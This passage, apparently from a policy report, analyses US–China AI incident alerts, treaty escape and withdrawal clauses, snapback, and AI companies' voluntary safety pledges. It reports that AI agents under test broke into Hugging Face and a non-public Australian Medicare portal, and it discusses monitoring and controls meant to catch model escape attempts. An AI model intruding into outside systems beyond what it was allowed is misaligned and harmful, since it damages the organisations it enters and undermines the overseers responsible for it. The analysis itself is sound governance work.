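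The dispute over chip controls has so far stayed separate from talks on AI cooperation. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead, and the Chinese account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

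### What the two governments have not defined

When the White House announced the channel, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that in mid-November public documents still did not say what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

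The threshold for sending a notice matters most, and experts VOA interviewed would set it differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects notices when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company as they did into Hugging Face, Triolo's test would have required a notice, but Chan's probably would not have. A test based on harm keeps the number of alerts manageable, but it misses intrusions that look like preparation for an attack, which may be the ones most likely to frighten a government.

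Staffing is partly a domestic problem. Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to them. The United States has no general federal rule like this. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to a state office. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended, so an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report during it.

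It also isn't clear which officials should answer. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, are economic policymakers. An alert about a power grid would concern cyber and military agencies, and Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. The staff would need instructions on which alerts to handle themselves and which to escalate immediately.

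Public discussion has paid the least attention to what happens after an alert. The recipient might ask questions, request logs or demand that the other side shut a model down, and it might wait an hour or a week for a reply. The fullest public list of these issues comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to Chinese state television. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") said that the governments needed to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also called for consequences for failing to report, which goes further than anything Bessent has publicly proposed. It argued that without reports, nobody can build the record of cases needed to understand how the risks are changing.

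### Whether the November round took place

The governments had promised another exchange in November. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when it would happen, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover model-testing methods and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November.

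By early December, no one had confirmed that the meeting took place, and neither government had said that the channel was working. They may have met without announcing it, or the meeting may have been delayed. The slow start makes it harder to establish the routine contact that would make an alert believable. If a serious incident happened in the meantime, officials would have to communicate through embassies and any personal contacts they have.

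### The Shenzhen understanding

The main result on AI from the Shenzhen summit of 19 November concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records two versions of this commitment. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not.

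There is no joint text, so nobody can say which version binds the two countries. In the account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control", but the account does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The nuclear understanding in Peru was also short and impossible to verify, but both governments included it in their published accounts.

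The word "involved" is also a problem, because an officer who approved a hundred targets in ten minutes would be involved in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If an AI-guided strike went wrong, the other side could not show that anyone had broken a promise, and the governments would have to argue about what they had agreed as well as what had happened. Still, the statement might help a commander resist pressure to automate, and it gives the dialogue a subject on which both leaders have said broadly similar things.

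### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how a late warning can become a separate grievance. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

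The incident's known damage was minor, but Australia learned of it at least ten weeks after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI did. By then the government had reason to ask what else the company had found and not mentioned, a question that an apology for the intrusion does not answer. It had more reason to ask because OpenAI had published a long report on the Hugging Face breach in August.

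The two delays need different remedies. A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after discovery. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model played a part in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the breach had counted as serious, a similar rule would have brought Australia's notice forward to 5 September at the latest. Only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found out.

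OpenAI may have wanted to be sure of its facts before alarming a government. That is a fair reason to delay a full report, but not to delay a first message saying that something has happened and an investigation has begun. The nuclear convention separates the first message from the full report for this reason.

The US–China channel would not have covered this case. AI agents can break into computers anywhere, and a warning system between two countries leaves all the others dependent on the company choosing to warn them. The nuclear convention handles this better because it requires a state to notify every country that an accident may affect.

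### Secrets and blame

Companies and governments have good reasons to resist reporting, because a useful alert may describe a software flaw that the recipient could exploit, or reveal that a country has a model that can break into a well-defended network. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The first alert can leave most of that out. A hospital under attack needs to know which machines are affected, whether the agent is still active and how to shut it out, but not how the developer trained the model. The sender could give the details later, in confidence, to a small group of technicians or to a neutral body. The alert would still reveal some secrets, since a rival can infer something about what the model can do from the fact that an accident happened. A government unwilling to accept this will report only what it expects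 the other side to find anyway.

Blame may be the harder problem. Suppose a government loses 2 units through embarrassment and repairs if it admits an accident, 10 if it hides the accident and the other side finds out, and nothing if the accident stays hidden. The government does better to report as long as the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. If the other side can also use the report to demand new terms, and that raises the loss from admitting the accident to 6, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is above 60 per cent. If the accident involves an AI agent that leaves few traces, the chance of discovery may well fall between those figures.

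The parties to an agreement have a strong reason to keep incident notices separate from the review triggers that reopen its terms. If every notice gave a rival the chance to renegotiate, governments would report less, and the parties would know less about the dangers when they did review the terms.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, but crimes and accidents are not protected, and the regulator can still act on evidence it finds for itself. An AI agreement could treat reports in the same way. A government that promptly reported an accident would still have to repair the damage, but the other side could not use the report to justify suspending inspections or raising its own cap. The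 government would lose that protection if inspectors later found that it had lied.

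## Temporary escape, withdrawal and restored restrictions

A government can report an incident honestly and still be unable to keep all its promises afterwards. After a serious cyberattack, its legislature might insist on training a stronger defensive model than the cap allows. If the agreement makes no allowance for this, the government will probably break it. An escape clause would let the government suspend one obligation temporarily, usually by giving something up in return, and remain a member. Many agreements also have a withdrawal clause for parties that want to leave permanently, and a few have a snapback, which restores lifted restrictions unless the parties agree to keep them lifted.

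### Paying to break a rule for a while

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models escape clauses, which almost all trade agreements have. In the model, two countries both gain from low trade barriers, but in any year a shock may give an industry so much political influence that its government badly wants to protect it. Each government knows its own current situation, but neither can foresee future shocks.

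A government has three options each year. It can keep its barriers low, raise them and openly pay a penalty *k*, or raise them without paying. If it raises them without paying, cooperation ends for good. If it pays, the other country doesn't retaliate, partly because it may need the clause itself one day. The choice depends on *B*, the gain from raising barriers that year, and *K*, the largest penalty worth paying to keep the agreement alive:

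- If *B* is less than *k*, the government complies.
- If *B* is at least *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it pays and escapes.
- If *B* and *k* are both above *K*, it breaks the agreement.

The earlier prisoners' dilemma shows how narrow the range of useful penalties can be. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 got 3 a round for complying, 5 for cheating and 1 a round after a collapse. If one round in five brings a crisis that raises the payoff from cheating to 7, a state without an escape clause breaks the agreement at the first crisis. Cheating then is worth 8.5 in total, from 7 now and 1 a round afterwards, while complying for ever is worth 7.5.

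With an escape clause, the state gets 7 − *k* in a crisis, where *k* is the penalty for escaping, and then goes back to complying. Its later rounds bring 3.8 − 0.2*k* on average, which is worth 5.7 − 0.3*k* today. Escaping is therefore worth 12.7 − 1.3*k* in total, which is at least the 8.5 from walking out as long as *k* is no more than about 3.2. The penalty must also be above 2, the gain from cheating in an ordinary round. With a penalty of 1, the state would escape in every round and the agreement would restrain nobody. With a penalty of 4, it would walk out at the first crisis. With a penalty of 2.5, it complies in ordinary rounds, and in a crisis it uses the escape clause, accepts the penalty and stays in the agreement.

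The other state also benefits from the clause, even if it gets nothing in the rounds when its rival escapes. The agreement is worth 6 to that state with the clause and about 5.2 without, because without the clause the first crisis would end the agreement.

Impatient governments need a lower penalty for temporary escape. At a discount factor of 0.5, the highest penalty this state would accept falls to about 2.3, which leaves little room above 2. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, cooperation can survive at any discount factor if the penalty is low enough, but with a very low penalty the parties would escape much of the time.

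Trade law offers some evidence that countries make more use of escape clauses that carry smaller penalties. A country that used the main escape clause in the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. American industries brought 92 cases under the US version between 1975 and 1990, and 13 won protection. Countries worldwide used anti-dumping duties, which require no compensation, more than two thousand times between 1970 and the time Rosendorff and Milner wrote. The two figures cover different countries and periods, so the comparison is only suggestive, and Rosendorff and Milner left a proper test to others.

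Their scheme is attractive for AI partly because nobody has to decide whether an emergency is real. The price discourages states from using it frivolously, and an international body only has to confirm that the state has paid. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, by contrast, there was no agreed procedure or price for doing so.

Suspending a limit on AI training is harder to reverse than raising a tariff, because a model trained during the suspension still exists when it ends. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements, have no escape clause, and irreversibility may be one reason. In an AI treaty, escape clauses would suit obligations that a state can resume without having gained much in the meantime, such as a deadline for moving chips to declared sites. If the parties did allow an emergency training run, they would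 at least want the model kept under joint guard and deleted afterwards.

### What the law provides when a treaty doesn't

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for leaving a treaty (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 54, a party can leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if every other party consents. Under Article 56, if the treaty says nothing about leaving, a party has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the party must give at least 12 months' notice. If drafters omit a withdrawal clause to avoid an argument, then, probably no party can leave without the others' consent.

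Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above the cap would almost certainly qualify, but a late inspection report probably would not. The injured party can suspend or end a two-party treaty, while the other parties to a larger treaty can do so by unanimous agreement. A single party can also suspend a larger treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as cheating on an arms limit may. A state that discovered a rival's breakout could therefore stop complying without first persuading every other member.

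Article 62, the rule on fundamental change of circumstances described earlier, lets a party suspend a treaty as well as leave it, unless the party's own breach caused the change. According to Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, the rule is well established in customary law but available only in exceptional circumstances.

The International Court of Justice has twice rejected arguments that advances in technology or knowledge released a state from a treaty. Iceland had promised Britain in 1961 that disputes over any wider fishing zone could go to the Court. When it widened the zone in 1972, it said that circumstances had changed, which the Court took to mean advances in fishing techniques. The Court ruled in 1973 that a change can justify leaving a treaty only if it makes the remaining obligations essentially different from those the state accepted.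 In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty on Danube dams, partly because new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and the treaty had clauses that let the parties adapt to it.

Better algorithms would be weak grounds for leaving a compute treaty because everyone, including Scher and colleagues, already expects them. Review triggers would weaken the case for leaving further by giving the parties another way to respond to algorithmic progress.

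A state would have a better chance if an unforeseen advance made its obligations much heavier. Suppose a sudden breakthrough in chip design gave an ordinary home computer more capacity than 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters. The duty to move clusters to declared sites would then cover computers in millions of households. A state could plausibly argue that it had never accepted such a duty, especially if the preamble stated that the treaty relied on dangerous hardware being rare and easy to find.

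A breakthrough that let developers train dangerous models on a few old chips would do more damage to the treaty but might give a state weaker grounds for leaving. The cap would no longer protect anyone, but complying would be no harder than before. The parties could list such a discovery in the treaty as a review trigger or as grounds for withdrawal.

The convention's procedure is also slow, so an AI treaty would need faster rules of its own. A state relying on Article 60 or 62 must give its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties have a year to settle the matter before either can request conciliation. The conciliators then have another year to produce a non-binding report. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, and China acceded with a reservation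 to the article on conciliation.

### How often states leave

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 per cent) had lost at least one member through withdrawal. The share was 14 per cent for treaties from the first five years after the war and much smaller for recent ones. Helfer's count includes some cases in which a state dropped an outdated treaty or moved to its replacement, but it leaves out threats to leave and withdrawal notices that states revoked before they took effect.

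Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a narrower definition, counting only exits in which one state left while others remained bound. He found 572 between 1945 and 2010. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that had left. States outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention, and leaving a security or economic treaty damaged cooperation on other subjects too. This loss of cooperation matters, but a government that expected to win an AI race would probably accept it.

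States that threaten to leave an international organisation usually stay. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that governments carry out only about one threat in ten. They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, and about half of the states that left later returned. In their account, withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain for change. States losing power are more likely to leave, because they expect to have less influence later. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal notice before it took effect.

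In their data, states were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than others, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone drafting an AI treaty with strict inspections. But a state that returns to a postal or cultural body after ten years finds much the same organisation, whereas ten years outside a compute treaty would be long enough to build whatever the treaty prohibited.

### What departing states said and did

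Governments rarely admit that they are leaving an agreement because they want what it forbids. Their stated reasons can still be sincere, so it helps to compare those reasons with the timing of the withdrawal and with what each government did next.

Japan announced on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. In his note to the Americans, Ambassador Saito (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*) said that Japan wanted to restrict "aggressive war vessels" and abolish the ratio system, which limited its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British total. Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reported that Japan hoped for a new treaty within two years and offered to scrap half its navy if all three powers accepted the same upper limit. Replying for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull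 (1934) regretted the decision but accepted that any nation could choose not to renew the treaty.

The timing followed from the treaty, which could end on 31 December 1936 only if a member gave notice by the end of 1934. Japan did want equality, but it had other motives too. Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) described senior naval officers joyfully sending the news to their commanders by wireless, and Wright (2021) connects the decision to the growing power of militarist factions. During the notice period, Japanese designers worked on the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced over 60,000 tons, against the old limit of 35,000. Builders laid its keel in November 1937. The two years of notice gave the other navies time to negotiate the 1936 treaty and its escalator clause, but also gave Japan time to prepare.

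North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the NPT in March 1993. It complained about American military exercises with South Korea and about bias at the IAEA, which had demanded the special inspection over undeclared plutonium a few weeks earlier. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the treaty's three-month notice period ended. Under a deal the following year, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The notice period gave the two sides time to bargain, though the other side had to make concessions.

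The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming that only one day of its original notice remained. According to Finke, it gave hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution as its reasons. The one-day claim was doubtful, because the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but has no provision for pausing one for a decade. Many treaty members never recognised the withdrawal, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

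In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Bush said the treaty stopped his government from developing defences against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. This was three months after the attacks of 11 September, but Bush had promised missile defences during his election campaign, and the treaty restricted the tests he wanted. Work on an interceptor site in Alaska began two days after the treaty ended.

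Russia called the decision a mistake but responded mildly at first. It signed a new agreement on nuclear warheads with the United States in May 2002, then said in June that it would no longer observe START II, an earlier treaty that had never taken effect. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. Withdrawal can therefore have harmful consequences long after the government that chose it has left office.

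In February 2019 the United States announced that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It said that Russia had built a prohibited missile, an accusation its NATO allies supported and Russia denied. This was a claim of material breach under the Vienna Convention. The United States suspended its obligations immediately, without waiting for the six months' notice to end.

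The timing suggests that China's missiles were also a motive. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but stayed in it for nearly five more years. During that time China, which had never joined, expanded its own force of such missiles, and President Trump mentioned China when he announced his plan to leave. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia had offered not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped that restraint in August 2025.

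### Four months or twelve

The two detailed proposals for withdrawing from an AI treaty address different risks. Finke is mainly worried that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, could acquire enough chips for a training run at the cap and begin building a data centre for them. Members would then need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four, so he proposes a four-month notice period. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. He assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent such a project, and says he wouldn't include a withdrawal clause without a credible outside challenger.

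The version of the MIRI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must cooperate with the treaty's agency to certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face the escalating measures described earlier.

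Finke's four months would be poor protection against a member that gives notice because it intends to race. They reflect how long an outsider takes to build a data centre, and a member may already have one. A training cap doesn't stop a country from running existing models on 100,000 H100s under inspection. Once it left, that country could perform the 10^24 FLOP allowed by the MIRI cap on those chips in less than three hours.

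The other members would at least have four months to prepare, but only if they responded immediately. If they took six weeks to decide to leave too, they would remain bound for six weeks after their rival had left. The Washington treaty avoided this because one member's notice ended the obligations of all. An AI treaty could instead let the others give their own notice within, say, a month and leave on the same day as the first member.

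A twelve-month notice period would give the other states more time, but not if the departing state cheated during it. By the figures in Gan's main example, a follower that started cheating on the day it gave notice, a year into the pause, would overtake the leader in 8.6 months, more than three months before the leader was free to respond. Long notice helps only if inspectors stay in place and the other states can suspend their own obligations when inspectors find cheating.

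MIRI's certification would solve this problem if the departing state complied, since a country without chips can't race. But a state that intends to race has no reason to hand over its chips, and would probably refuse to cooperate or leave without notice. North Korea expelled its inspectors before it left the NPT. The rule is useful mainly because refusal would expose the state's intentions. But the draft sets no dates within the 12 months, so a government could stall until the last few weeks. Requiring it to seal its largest clusters in the first month would give the others most of the year to respond.

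The rule would also be hard to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Neither is likely to dismantle its chip industry because it wants to leave a treaty, and forcing either to do so could start a war. The threat is more credible for smaller countries, but it might keep them from joining. A state would lose its chips even if it left only because it disliked the inspectors or the cost, and had no plans to build superintelligence.

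Members want to be able to leave quickly when an outsider is advancing fast, but they also want long notice when a rival leaves, so no single notice period suits both situations. The treaty could require four months' notice if its technical body confirmed an outside project and 12 months' otherwise. A great power in a hurry might not wait the full 12 months, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty, and the other members could suspend their obligations under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

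### Snapback and the Iran nuclear deal

A snapback protects a party that lifts restrictions in return for promises it can't be sure of. In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States agreed to lift sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the United Nations sanctions.

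Security Council Resolution 2231 avoided this by requiring a vote to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than a vote to restore them. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". If the Council did not adopt a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore force their return by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could block it. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

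The United States was the first to try the snapback, in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored. The drafters had removed the veto but had not said whether a state that left the deal could still use the snapback.

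Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the nuclear deal. By 2025 Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites in June, Iran restricted inspections. On 28 August, with the deadline for restoring UN sanctions approaching, the three governments started the 30-day process for doing so. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree.

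On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September without anyone needing to cast a veto.

Iran, Russia and China called the procedure invalid. They argued that the Europeans had failed to keep the deal themselves, partly by retaining sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023, and had not properly completed its dispute process. The Europeans replied that they had begun that process in January 2020 and that Iran had started violating the deal before they kept those sanctions. On 18 October the three governments told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions within days. Russia and China could not veto the return of the UN sanctions under the procedure,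 but they refused to recognise them and could not be made to enforce them.

Under the MIRI draft, China or the United States can end an emergency cut in the training cap after 30 days by refusing to renew it. An AI treaty could strengthen these cuts with a snapback, which would keep a cut in force until the Council voted to end it, so neither state could block a tighter cap alone. The state asking for the cut would have to obey it too, which should discourage frivolous requests, except from a state that is already ahead and would be glad to freeze its rivals where they are. The treaty could let any such cut lapse after a year unless inspectors confirmed the danger.

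Restoring a cap also can't undo what happened while the limit was looser. Iran kept the knowledge and much of the equipment it had gained, and a developer would keep any model it had trained under the higher cap. Before raising a cap, the parties would need to agree on what would happen to those models if the lower cap were restored. They could agree, for instance, that inspectors would hold the only copies.

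## Voluntary pledges by AI companies under pressure

An AI company can loosen its own safety policy by publishing a new version, whereas a state needs other states' agreement to change a treaty and usually has to give notice to leave one. A joint pledge puts a little more pressure on a company because journalists and officials can compare the signatories, but each company still decides what its promise requires.

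### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They agreed to test models before release with outside help, share information about risks, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model. The other five covered outside reports of flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting on models' abilities and limits, research on social risks, and the use of AI on problems such as disease. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

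The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress passed no such law, so the pledge outlasted the Biden administration. After the 2024 election, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, reporters asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Only some, including Inflection AI, said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a reference to the commitments from its website, then said after press reports that it still stood by them. Because the pledge had no procedure for leaving, outsiders could not tell from the removal alone whether Anthropic had left.

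At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and say what level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and published it in August.

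### What the compliance studies measured

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

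These scores measure how much companies disclosed, which can differ a lot from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. A company could also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignored. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not run its own monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify.

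*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, assessed 12 of the frameworks that companies published after Seoul against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only about 52 per cent. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but the result suggests that a company could follow its framework fully and still leave serious risks uncontrolled.

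Even good compliance would not prove that a pledge changed what companies did because, as FedScoop points out, they might have done the same work without the White House. To test whether a pledge had an effect, researchers would need a case in which keeping it put a company at a disadvantage.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safeguards the policy required for them. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

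The company widened the exception in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to disclose more, through Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals, and regular Risk Reports on the company's models.

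Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would no longer be able to study the most advanced models. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities had proved less clear than it had hoped, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no company could meet the highest security standards without help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead.

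Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts the company. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without ever reaching a point where someone had to raise the alarm. He also took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology.

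Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company in the middle of the field, since its pause would barely slow the others. But the new condition is easy to avoid. A company with customers and investors waiting for its next model will rarely feel sure that its lead is significant, and if the two leading companies each think the other is close behind, neither has to stop. The change is also in some tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed, but critics would find it hard to prove a breach because Anthropic sets its own thresholds.

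### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

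This works like a review trigger, but OpenAI both measures the event and decides the response. The condition could also be met often. If OpenAI had five rivals, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

The clause becomes more dangerous if every company adopts it. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 8, 7 and 3 on a ten-point scale. The two more careful companies could both drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions should slow this decline, and the duty to announce a change gives critics a chance to object. Anthropic's version 3.0 goes further in one respect, because it lets the company carry on if a rival is close behind, even if that rival hasn't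 released anything dangerous.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a different weakness in OpenAI's policy. Under the 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release. Only a model at the next level, "Critical", needed them during development as well. But the breach happened during testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of it.

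OpenAI tightened its practice in several ways besides its new monitoring rule. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules. In September, OpenAI classed a model as Critical for the first time. It gave GPT-6 Astra that rating because of its hacking abilities, which triggered the stricter duties on development. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that at the end of that month OpenAI announced it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. These steps deal with accidents inside OpenAI, but they would not stop it from using the clause about rivals, the part of the policy most exposed to competition.

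### The White House Accord, clause by clause

President Trump published the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 on Truth Social as one page of text and one of signatures. According to Hindustan Times, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had joined the 2023 commitments, so the new pledge covers fewer companies than the old one.

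The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The main clauses are these:

| Clause | What the companies say they should do | What each company can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | What counts as robust, aligned or unintended |
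| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls operate as intended | Who the auditor is, how it tests, and whether to publish the results |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed | What happens if managers disagree |
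| Meetings | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | How often to meet and how to settle disputes |
| Future law | Accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law | When, and in what form |

The first clause responds to the summer's incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its wording on hacking followed disclosures by three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The clause usefully covers training as well as release, since the three companies' models had reached outside systems during testing. But it does not limit a company's compute use or pace of development.

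The audit clause has a serious gap, although it looks like the strongest check. An auditor who assesses whether controls operate "as intended" compares a company's practice with the company's own intentions. If the company intends its controls to catch only half of all escape attempts, and they do, the auditor can report success. Business Standard points out that the Accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticizes the freedom companies retain to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

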